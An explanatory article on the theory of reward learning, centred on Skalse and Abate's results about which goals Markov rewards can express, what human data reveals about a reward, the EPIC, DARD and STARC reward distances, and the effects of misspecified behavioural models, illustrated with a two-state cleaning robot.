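# Reward learning theory: Skalse and Abate on which goals can be inferred from data and safely optimised

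## Goals written as reward functions, and what they cannot express

Reward learning theory is the mathematical study of how an AI system can infer a goal from human behaviour or preferences, and of what happens when the system pursues that goal. It grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to score as high as it can. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the system takes. A programmer can write the reward function for chess in one line, but nobody can do that for considerate driving or good advice, because people know only implicitly what they want there. Researchers therefore try to learn the reward function from people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned this idea into a research direction in which a system learns a reward function by interacting with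 the user and then optimises it.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, worked mostly between 2022 and 2024 on when inferring a goal from data and optimising it comes with a guarantee. Some of the papers are by the two of them alone. The rest have other co-authors, including Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, Adam Gleave, David Krueger, Jacek Karwowski and Lukas Fluri.

### A robot with two rooms

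For example, a cleaning robot is always in one of two states, at its dock or in the kitchen. At the dock it can charge or try the kitchen door. In the kitchen it can clean or return to the dock. The door sticks, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves the robot at the dock. The other actions always succeed. At each step, the reward function gives 2 for cleaning, 1 for charging, −1 for trying the door and 0 for returning to the dock. Together with a starting state (the dock) and a discount rate γ, these form a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The discount rate, here 0.8, multiplies a reward t steps from now by γᵗ. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier steps.

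A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return, written J, is the average discounted sum of the rewards it collects. Suppose the robot tries the door until it opens and then cleans for ever. The first attempt is certain and counts as 1. The second has probability 0.25 and a discount of 0.8, so it counts as 0.2. Continuing this way gives 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 discounted attempts. All steps, discounted, add up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, which leaves 3.75 for cleaning. These totals are the policy's visit counts. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives a return of 3.75 × 2 − 1.25 × 1 = 6.25. A robot that charges for ever has a visit count of 5 for charging and a return of 5. The ranking of all policies by J is called the policy ordering, and here it puts cleaning above charging.

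In general, J(π) is the inner product η(π) · R, where η(π) lists the policy's visit counts and R lists the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the version with one entry for every combination of state, action and next state. The visit counts depend only on the environment and the policy, and J is linear in R, so many questions about goals can be restated as questions about the geometry of visit counts.

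### Inferring the reward from people

If a person steers the robot and an observer tries to infer the person's reward function from their behaviour, the observer is doing inverse reinforcement learning. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how the person's reward function produces their behaviour. Most of the literature uses one of three such models.

The simplest model assumes that the person only ever takes the best action. The others use Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At the dock, Q* is 6.25 for trying the door and 1 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 6 for charging once and then trying the door. A Boltzmann-rational person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), so a mistake is rarer the more expected return it loses. The person tries the door 56% of the time with β = 1 and 92% of the time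 with β = 10.

Under the maximal causal entropy model, the person maximises expected return plus a bonus at each step, equal to α times the entropy (the randomness) of their choice. The resulting policy again has an exponential form, but its values include the future bonuses. Skalse and Abate motivate the model with a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, since a boundedly rational person tends to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. In the robot's world, the two noisy models predict different behaviour. Under maximal causal entropy with α = 1, the person tries the door only 39% of the time, because the dock offers two nearly equal options to randomise between, while the kitchen has one obvious best action. An observer who saw 39% and assumed Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that charging beats trying the door, because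 their model is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match how the person chooses.

Comparisons are the other main source of data. A person sees two outputs, such as the two short poems about an optimistic goldfish in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and picks the better one. Researchers usually assume Boltzmann noise here too, so if the outputs have returns G₁ and G₂, the person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))). Whatever the source, several reward functions may fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited, which is called partial identifiability.

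### The agenda and its forecast

Skalse set out the programme in February 2025, at the end of his doctorate, in a post titled *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. He asks which formal language people should use to give goals to AI systems, and how similar two reward functions must be before it is safe to optimise one instead of the other. He also asks how to measure the difference between them (his own answer is a family of distances called STARC metrics) and what goes wrong when that difference is large. His remaining questions are which learning methods converge on a good reward function, how badly they fail when their assumptions about people are wrong, and how to optimise a reward function whose margin of error is known.

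Skalse defends studying reward functions even though language models learn mostly by imitating text. Although developers do fine-tune these models with rewards, he thinks they could get similar results from supervised training or prompting. But he argues that imitation has limits, using chess as an example. A program trained on the games of strong human players can reach their level, and perhaps go a little beyond it by combining the best of many players, while a program that invents new strategies and outclasses everyone needs something like reward maximisation. In his view, every other way of giving a system a goal depends on what people already know how to do. He also wants explicit, quantitative guarantees, and doubts that experiments alone can supply them for very powerful systems.

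He adds that the theory concerns sequential decision problems in general, whatever algorithm produced the policy. He compares it to game theory, which helps to explain conflicts between people who never compute an equilibrium. This comparison is weaker than the chess argument, because a theorem about reward-maximising policies constrains a trained model only to the extent that the model's behaviour comes close to maximising something.

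The agenda addresses outer alignment, the problem of specifying the right goal. Skalse grants that it does almost nothing for interpretability (reading a model's workings from its internals) or for inner alignment (getting the trained system to adopt the specified goal), and that inner alignment may well be the bigger problem. He wrote that, with somewhat more attention to the field, a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" was realistic in perhaps one to three years, or between early 2026 and early 2028. When a commenter asked whether he meant that the agenda would come close to solving outer alignment, he said yes, because it would either prove how reward learning can solve the problem or explain precisely why it cannot.

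### What it means to express a goal

All of this assumes that the person's goal is a scalar Markov reward function, which assigns a single number to each step regardless of what happened earlier. Skalse and Abate (2024) tested that assumption in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*.

Whether a reward function can express a goal depends on what "express" means. If it means only that the desired policy is the optimal one, nearly every goal can be expressed. For any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for all others is enough. A few goals can't be expressed even in this sense. No reward function makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if the even mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

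Skalse and Abate therefore make the stricter demand that the reward function reproduce the whole policy ordering. Their reason is that training in a complex environment almost never finds the optimal policy, so the reward function must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. The impossibility results below depend on this demand.

### Several objectives at once

Suppose the robot's owner keeps separate scores for cleaning (2 per step) and charging (1 per step), and wants the lower of the two expected scores to be as high as possible. The policy of going to clean gives expected scores of 7.5 for cleaning and 0 for charging, while the policy of charging for ever gives 0 and 5. The lower score is 0 in both cases, so the owner is indifferent between them. Under a third policy, the robot tries the door on one step in five while it is at the dock, and cleans for ever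 once it gets through. Its visit counts are exactly halfway between those of the other two policies, and its scores are 3.75 and 2.5, so the owner strictly prefers it. No reward function can produce this ranking, because expected return is linear in visit counts. The third policy's return must be the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

The general result covers any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ under k reward functions. If some scalar Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then so does a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a linear function of its visit counts. A reward function that reproduces the ranking must give equal returns to any two policies that agree on all k expected returns. The achievable visit counts fill a solid region of the flat space they lie in, so this equality extends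 to the whole space. A linear function that is constant wherever k other linear functions are constant must be a weighted combination of them.

Outside degenerate cases, that rules out maximising the worst score, ranking objectives in strict priority, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one score subject to a minimum on another. A clinic has a goal of this last kind if it wants the cheapest treatment plan that meets a fixed standard of care. The result resembles John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about adding individual utilities into a group utility. Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and arbitrary lotteries over them, whereas policies can produce only some lotteries over infinitely many histories, so extending it was not straightforward.

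It is less clear how much this limitation matters in practice. An engineer can often get an acceptable plan by giving the standard of care a very large weight. Skalse and Abate leave open how much regret, meaning return lost compared with a better policy, such an approximation could cause.

### Risk

Many people would take a guaranteed reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function, one that flattens as it rises, to the total reward. With a square root, the guaranteed option is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Taking the square root of each step's reward is not equivalent, because two steps of 4 would then count as 2 + 2 = 4, while the square root of their total is 2.83.

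Skalse and Abate proved that, when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no reward function can express several common forms of risk aversion. Let G₁ and G₂ be the discounted totals that two reward functions assign to complete histories. If the two totals rank all histories alike, then G₁ = bG₂ + a for some constant a and some positive b. The totals can therefore differ only in scale and by a constant shift, which excludes the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utility functions that economists use for risk aversion.

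The proof uses a variant of binary notation. When γ is at least 0.5, every number from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) is a sum of some of the terms 1, γ, γ², and so on. A history can therefore realise any discounted proportion of two kinds of step, depending on their order, and this supplies enough points to force the two linear functions to match up to scale and shift. Skalse and Abate were unsure whether the theorem needs the condition on γ, but a counterexample shows that it needs some such condition. With γ = 0.1 and three available actions, rewards of 0, 1 and 5 rank histories by the first action, then by the second, and so on, because later steps can never make up an earlier gap. Rewards of 0, 2 and 5 give the same ranking, yet no change of scale and shift turns one total into the other. This matters little in practice, where γ is typically 0.9 or more.

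A more important workaround is to consider only the histories that can occur in one given environment. If each state in that environment can be reached by only one history, as in a tree, the designer can set the reward at the final states to any function of the total. But the designer must know the environment in detail, and the reward function stops working as intended when the environment changes.

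### Abilities rather than events

Skalse and Abate also introduced a class they call modal tasks. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The robot must remain able to return but need not do so, and whether it can return depends on how the world works. Formally, a modal reward function R(s, a, τ) takes the transition probabilities τ as an extra input.

For any single environment, an ordinary reward function is enough, because we can substitute that environment's τ and use the resulting numbers as rewards. But no single ordinary reward function works in every environment unless the dependence on τ makes no difference to the policy ordering. For example, if the kitchen door locks behind the robot in one house but not in another, the penalty for entering the kitchen has to differ between the two houses.

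The proof takes two lines because the impossibility half restates the definition of a task that depends on the transition function τ. The argument around the proof matters more. Someone must already know the environment to list by hand every state with no way back, but reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody knows in advance. Research on avoiding side effects, which aims to keep options open, has much the same structure.

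### Why the utility theorem does not close the gap

A common defence of reward functions rests on a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944. It states that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Defenders infer that rational preferences must therefore have a reward function too.

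The four axioms do not guarantee that a reward function exists, because the theorem allows any utility function over outcomes. When the outcomes are whole histories, a scalar Markov reward can express only utilities that are discounted sums of rewards from individual steps. The cautious person with the square-root utility satisfies all four axioms but has no such reward function. The theorem's setting also differs from reinforcement learning, since it assumes finitely many outcomes and preferences over every lottery, including lotteries that no policy could produce.

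*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reports the result of Michael Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies exactly when those preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom says that putting the same step before two possible futures must multiply the difference in their value by γ, whatever the step is. Risk aversion violates this condition because a large early gain makes later gains matter less. It is hard to see why such preferences should count as irrational.

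The goal of maximising the worst score is easier to criticise. The robot's owner was indifferent between two policies but preferred an even mixture of them, which violates the independence axiom, so a defender of rewards can reply that the goal is at fault. That reply depends on which lotteries the axiom covers. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axioms only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising. On that reading, the entropy bonus of the maximal causal entropy model follows from the axioms instead of violating them.

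### Richer languages and their price

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues, including Skalse, compared 17 ways of stating a goal, including alternatives to Markov rewards. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first formalism can express every policy ordering that the second can, in every finite environment.

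They found no practical formalism that can express every goal the others can. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "eventually" and "never", can express "never try the door". A robot that tries the door with any fixed probability above zero at each step will eventually fail, so the value drops abruptly from 1 to 0 as that probability leaves zero. A Markov reward cannot express this goal because its expected return can only change gradually. But a formula in this logic is either true or false of a history, so in a deterministic world it cannot rank three deterministic policies as good, better and best, as a Markov reward can. Scoring by long-run average reward ignores anything that happens only near the start. Reward machines, which switch between reward functions according to what has happened so far, and regularised objectives, such as those with an entropy bonus, each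 express goals that the others cannot. Applying a function to the expected return can express "reach this outcome with probability at least one half, and more is no better", which scoring individual histories cannot.

Some formalisms, such as an arbitrary ranking of visit counts, can express nearly every goal. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is tractable to optimise in general, although they did not analyse tractability. In one of their constructions, multi-objective learning needs a separate reward function for each combination of state, action and next state to reach its full expressive power. That means eight reward functions for the cleaning robot, and ten million for an environment with a thousand states and ten actions. Other equivalences in the comparison require real numbers of unlimited precision, and the comparison covers only policies that ignore history.

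Narrower extensions seem practical. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints and some forms of risk aversion. They also sketch a method for modal tasks, which they do not implement, in which the system learns how well it could perform certain auxiliary tasks, such as returning to the start, and uses those estimates in its reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* notes that Markov rewards are still used largely because they suit dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind most planning and learning algorithms. Methods for learning a goal from people are less developed. In 2023 Subramani and colleagues could cite only preliminary efforts for reward machines, temporal logic and long-run averages.

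## What data can reveal about a reward, and how far apart two rewards are

Even when a reward function can express a person's goal, data about that person may not single it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how precisely each common kind of data can identify the reward function. They treat a data source as a function f, which turns the true reward function into what an observer sees in the long run, such as a policy or a complete set of comparisons. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The source therefore splits all reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and a learning algorithm can at best find the group that contains the true one.

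The intended use also splits reward functions into groups. Someone who only wants an optimal policy doesn't need to distinguish between two reward functions with the same optimal policies. If the goal is to compute g(R), the ambiguity is harmless exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

### Three changes that make no difference

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s'. Over a whole history the added terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Suppose the cleaning robot's kitchen has Φ = 10 and its dock has Φ = 0. Getting through the door now earns a reward of 7 instead of −1, cleaning earns 0 instead of 2, and returning to the dock earns −10. Going to clean still has a return of 6.25, but all of it now comes from getting through the door.

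S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. Trying the door gives a reward of −1 whether or not it opens. The reward could instead be 0 when the door opens and −4 when it sticks, because the door sticks with probability 0.25 and 0.25 × (−4) = −1. Steps that can't happen, such as charging and ending up in the kitchen, can have any reward. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

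Skalse and Abate proved that this list is complete. In a given environment with a given discount rate, two reward functions rank policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. For the robot, a reward function consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. S'-redistribution accounts for four of these dimensions and potential shaping for two, which leaves a two-dimensional plane. Positive scaling changes only the length of a vector in that plane, so each of the robot's possible goals, apart from complete indifference, corresponds to a direction in the plane.

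### What each kind of data leaves open

The table assumes unlimited data from one environment and a correct behavioural model with a known noise level. A fragment is a finite stretch of behaviour, and a whole history begins at a starting state and continues forever.

| Data | What stays undetermined | Enough for the policy ordering? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | No, only for the optimal policies |
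| Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy policy | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Scaling and rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero | Not always |
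| Noiseless comparisons of whole histories | At least equal-Φ shaping, scaling and rewards of unreachable steps | Not always |

Optimal behaviour reveals little about a reward. An optimal robot goes to clean whether charging is worth 1 or −100, so an observer can copy the robot but can't rank the policies it never follows. If a person has two equally good actions and always takes the same one, the observer can't tell that the other was as good. But a Boltzmann-rational person sometimes takes the worse action, and the observer can infer from the frequency of these mistakes how much return they lose.

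Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones for the same reason. Suppose a task lasts one step and has a good, a middling and a bad outcome, worth 3, 1 and 0. An even gamble between good and bad is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than the middling outcome. If the good outcome were worth 1.5, the gamble would be worth 0.75, which is worse than the middling outcome. A person who never makes mistakes ranks the three outcomes identically in both cases. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, the person prefers good to middling 88% of the time if good is worth 3, and 62% of the time if it is worth 1.5. The frequencies therefore determine the size of the gap in value as well as its sign. If the person compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, the observer can recover that step's exact reward.

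This depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If the person erred in 10% of comparisons however large the gap in reward, they would choose the better option 90% of the time under both versions, and the observer would learn only the ranking. The inference also takes a lot of data. With β = 1, a gap of 6 produces about one mistake in 400 comparisons and a gap of 7 about one in 1,100, so telling them apart takes thousands of repetitions of the same question.

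In 2023 it was still an open question exactly which rewards noiseless comparisons of whole histories cannot tell apart. Skalse and Abate's theorem on risk aversion implies that these comparisons determine the policy ordering if every history is possible and γ is at least 0.5. Their counterexample with γ = 0.1 shows that the comparisons do not always determine it.

### Why a learned reward may fail in a new environment

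The guarantees in the table hold only in the environment that produced the data. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with probability 0.5 each. One reward function gives (1, 1) for the two outcomes and another gives (2, 0). Both average 1, so they differ only by S'-redistribution, and no Boltzmann-rational behaviour can distinguish them. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the action is worth 1 under the first reward function and 1.8 under the second. An alternative action worth 1.5 would then be the better choice under the first but the worse choice under the second.

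The general result is much worse. Take any reward function R₁, any two sets of transition probabilities τ₁ and τ₂, and any function L(s, a). Then some R₂ differs from R₁ only by S'-redistribution under τ₁, yet has expected reward L(s, a) under τ₂ for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ. The learned reward function can therefore have any expected reward wherever the new environment differs from the old one. The theorem applies to every data source whose data is unchanged by S'-redistribution, including all three standard behavioural models.

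The theorem describes a worst case that relies on extreme rewards. In the example, rewards of −125.25 and 127.25 also average 1 when the probabilities are equal, but they average −100 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the new probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, reaching −100 would take rewards of −5,049 and 5,051. If all rewards were known to lie between −10 and 10, this small change in probabilities could shift the action's value by at most 0.18. A learning algorithm that favours small or simple reward functions may avoid the extreme cases, but then the guarantee comes from that preference and not from the data.

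Noisy comparisons can also help because they detect S'-redistribution. Rewards learned from them carry over to new probabilities as long as no new steps become possible. Observing the same person in several environments can help too. For example, an observer who knew that the action was worth 1 at both sets of odds could solve two equations to find that the rewards were (1, 1). Restricting reward functions to depend only on the state and action would rule out S'-redistribution, but an action's reward could then not depend on its outcome.

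### Measuring distance with EPIC and DARD

A learned reward function is rarely equivalent to the true one, so it matters how far apart they are. Euclidean distance is not a useful measure of this, because R and 100R can be very far apart even though they rank all policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward function by training a policy on it and scoring the policy's behaviour with the true reward function. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad score may reflect poor training instead of a poor reward function. A good score can also mislead. If a passenger prefers home to the office and the office to the airport, a car that has learned to rank the airport second will still drive home, but it will go to the airport instead of the office when the road home is closed.

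Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that needs no trained policy. It starts by converting each reward function to a canonical form, which is the same for all reward functions that differ by potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

Here S, A and S' are independent random draws from fixed distributions over states and actions. Shaping lowers the reward of every step out of s by Φ(s) and lowers the average reward out of s by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term for s' cancels γΦ(s') in the same way, and the last term removes a constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a sample of steps, which makes scale irrelevant. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent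 reward functions and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that following the optimal policy for R₂ instead of the one for R₁ lowers the true return by at most 16K‖R₁‖₂/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance. K depends on how well the sampled steps cover those that the two optimal policies take. The bound is very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and uniform sampling, K can be as large as 4,096, in which case the distance is multiplied by about 1.3 million times ‖R₁‖₂.

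EPIC did better in experiments than this bound suggests. In a maze task, reward functions learned by regression and from preferences had distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one. Policies trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward function. Two reward functions learned by an adversarial form of IRL had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies scored about −27 and −31. The pattern held in a second maze with the wall in a different place. But Gleave and colleagues also built a reward function with a false goal that random exploration rarely reaches. Its policy scored −30, yet its distance was 0.017 when they sampled steps from random behaviour. Adding steps from an expert to the sample raised the distance to 0.40.

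EPIC also evaluates reward functions on impossible steps, because it draws S and S' independently. A reward model that has never seen a robot teleport across a room will assign an arbitrary reward to that step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore introduced DARD, which draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

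Here S' follows from s, and S'' from s', after a random action A. The correlation step stays the same. In a simulated robot arm task, a reward function learned from preferences led to a policy return of 33, while one learned by regression led to 82. EPIC wrongly put the preference-based reward function slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for regression), while DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 against 0.050). DARD works poorly where all nearby steps have nearly the same reward, because it then mostly measures noise.

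### STARC

EPIC and DARD remove potential shaping but not S'-redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, designed a family of distances that removes both and so matches the policy-ordering theorem. Gleave, who led the work on EPIC, is one of the co-authors. A STARC metric has three steps:

1. Canonicalise with a linear map c that gives two reward functions the same form exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution.
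2. Normalise by dividing c(R) by its size under some norm, unless c(R) is zero.
3. Compare the results with a norm, or with any metric that agrees with a norm up to constant factors.

One choice for c is to fix any policy π and replace the reward with the expected value of R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S'), where V(s) is the expected return of following π from s. The result is the advantage of taking action a once and then following π, over following π throughout. Another choice is to take the equivalent reward function with the smallest Euclidean norm. Skalse and Abate use this as their standard choice. They then normalise by the Euclidean norm and take half the Euclidean distance, so that the distance between two rewards lies between 0 and 1.

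Skalse and colleagues proved two properties of every STARC metric d, for environments with finitely many states and actions. Soundness means that there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

So switching from π₁ to any policy that R₂ ranks at least as high loses at most a fixed multiple U of the distance, where the loss is measured under R₁ as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. Completeness is the converse. There is a positive constant L such that, for every R₁ and R₂, there are policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) for which switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂) under R₁. (The definition also requires a distance of 0 between two reward functions that are both indifferent between all policies.) Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors,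 so STARC is the only solution up to those factors. But U and L depend on the environment, and the theorems do not rule out a very large U or a very small L.

Suppose there is one state and three actions A, B and C, with true rewards (1, 0, −1) and learned rewards (1, −1, 0). With a single state, potential shaping only adds a constant to all rewards, and S'-redistribution does nothing. Both reward functions average zero, so they are already in canonical form. Both have length √2, so normalising them gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). These vectors are 60 degrees apart and the Euclidean distance between them is 1, so the STARC distance is half that, 0.5.

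A has the highest reward under both functions, so a system that fully optimises the learned one loses nothing. If the system instead starts with an even mix of A and B, its learned reward is 0 per step, the same as for always choosing C, so moving to C does not lower the learned reward. The true reward, however, falls from 0.5 to −1. That loss of 1.5 is 75% of the range from −1 to 1, and it is the largest possible here. Adding a little more B to the starting mix makes the learned reward strictly higher for C, with almost the same loss. The worst-case loss is this large because the definition of regret covers every pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues call this definition fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

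### The case against EPIC, and for it

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's regret bound compares the loss with the size of the reward function rather than the range of achievable returns. The size can be huge while the range is tiny, for instance when most of the reward is assigned to impossible steps. A policy could then have nearly the largest possible loss and still satisfy the bound. They proved that EPIC is not sound in their sense in any environment. It is not complete either, because it can assign a positive distance to reward functions that differ only by S'-redistribution and therefore rank policies in the same order. DARD has a related flaw, since rewards on impossible steps can still affect it, and Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound for it.

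EPIC has the advantage of needing no knowledge of how the environment works. Gleave and colleagues intended it to evaluate steps that are impossible in training, because they may become possible later. They also pointed out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, since regret is always zero where actions have no effect. EPIC's independence from the environment is valuable when a reward function will be used in a new environment. The reward functions (1, 1) and (2, 0) have a STARC distance of 0 at even odds, but this gives no guarantee when the odds change. Skalse and Abate show that if the transition probabilities change in even one state, data from any of the standard behavioural models are compatible with reward functions whose STARC distance in the new environment is as high as 1, the maximum, or arbitrarily close to it.

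The same happens when the discount rate changes, provided that actions affect where the agent goes. Shaping under the old rate γ₁ equals shaping under the new rate γ₂ plus a real bonus of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'). If Φ is large enough, this bonus can outweigh the rest of the reward. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can compute STARC with the new environment's probabilities or estimate it from samples. Both options require the evaluator to have access to the new environment before relying on the reward function there.

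### How well the distances work in practice

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated how strongly each measure correlated with regret between optimal policies, a narrower notion than the worst-case regret in their theorems. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric with the same Euclidean norms. With L1 norms, which add up absolute values, STARC reached 0.873. The choice of norm can matter more than the canonical form, since EPIC's canonical form reached only 0.052 with one poor combination of norms.

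STARC distances are harder to compute exactly in large environments. In a simulated robot arm task with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distances from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimate was about 0.9 for a reward function whose true distance was 0, because it differed from the true reward function only by potential shaping. For the exact opposite of the true reward function, the estimate was 1.7. They suggest that noise always adds to the estimate because the calculation sums absolute values. The estimates still ranked the four tested reward functions correctly, but they were too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

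Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) raise another objection in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They argue that STARC's best-performing versions need value functions, which can take about as much computation as training a policy. Avoiding that training was the reason for comparing reward functions directly. They propose a variant of EPIC that needs less computation, for cases where only a small share of steps is available. In a 10-by-10 grid, for example, there are at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but a robot that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400 of them.

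All of these distances also require a reference reward function. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends EPIC, DARD and STARC for datasets that contain the true rewards, but these are missing in most cases where someone needs to learn a goal from people. Even on benchmarks where the true reward is known, some researchers choose simpler measures. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two reward functions rank a set of histories. The paper's new learning method scored 0.72 on a simulated walking task, compared with 0.65 for the best older method, but on a running task it scored 0.60, compared with 0.88. The coefficient is easy to compute, but here it covers only histories from training, and a ranking of histories does not always determine which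 gambles between them are better.

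## When the model of the human or the training data is wrong

The guarantees for noisy behaviour assume that the learner has the right behavioural model. Nobody has such a model of people, so Skalse and Abate asked which errors in the model are harmless in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The learner assumes a model f, while the data come from a different model g. If the person's true reward function is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if every such R_H is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they order all policies the same way.

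The definition also requires f to identify the reward function, up to the same equivalence, when the data come from f. Otherwise f could satisfy the definition only because g never produces the policies that leave the reward function ambiguous under f. And g must never produce a policy that is impossible under f, since different algorithms would handle such data differently.

### Errors that do no harm

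The model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error. A learner that uses it infers that the actions it observes in each state are the optimal ones. This inference is right only if the person uses exactly the optimal actions, in which case the model is correct.

The Boltzmann model is more robust. A learner that uses it infers the right optimal policies whenever the person takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often. Suppose a single choice has three options worth 3, 1 and 0, and a person picks the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 infers that the best option is worth ln 8, or about 2.08, more than either of the others. It will choose the best option, but it values the other two equally, so if the best is unavailable it may choose the option worth 0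 over the one worth 1.

The Boltzmann model gives the correct ordering of all policies only if everything in it other than the temperature parameter β is correct. The same is true of the maximal causal entropy model and its entropy weight α. An error in either parameter multiplies the inferred reward function by a positive number, which does not change the ordering. For example, if the true β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, all inferred differences in value are twice as large as they should be.

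Skalse and Abate later argued that other sensible models should behave similarly. If a continuous behavioural model ignored the scale of the reward function, shrinking any reward function towards zero would not change the behaviour, so every reward function would produce the same behaviour as a reward of zero. Behaviour must therefore depend on how strong the preferences are, and an error about the unit of strength does not affect the ranking.

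### Small errors with large effects

The 2023 paper also showed that a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities rule out any guarantee of recovering exactly the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount rate would still give a nearly correct result. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced equivalence with a maximum STARC distance ε and proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct result.

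Suppose the person steering the cleaning robot discounts at γ₁ = 0.95 and the learner assumes γ₂ = 0.94. Potential shaping at the person's rate does not change their behaviour, but at the learner's rate it leaves a real bonus of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'). If Φ is 1,000 in the kitchen and 0 at the dock, this adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to every step that ends in the kitchen, where cleaning is truly worth 2. If Φ is −1,000 in the kitchen, it subtracts 10, and the robot should stay at the dock. Two people with these reward functions would behave identically at a discount rate of 0.95, but at 0.94 the reward functions lead to different behaviour. As the magnitude of Φ grows, the distance between the two reward functions approaches its maximum of 1.

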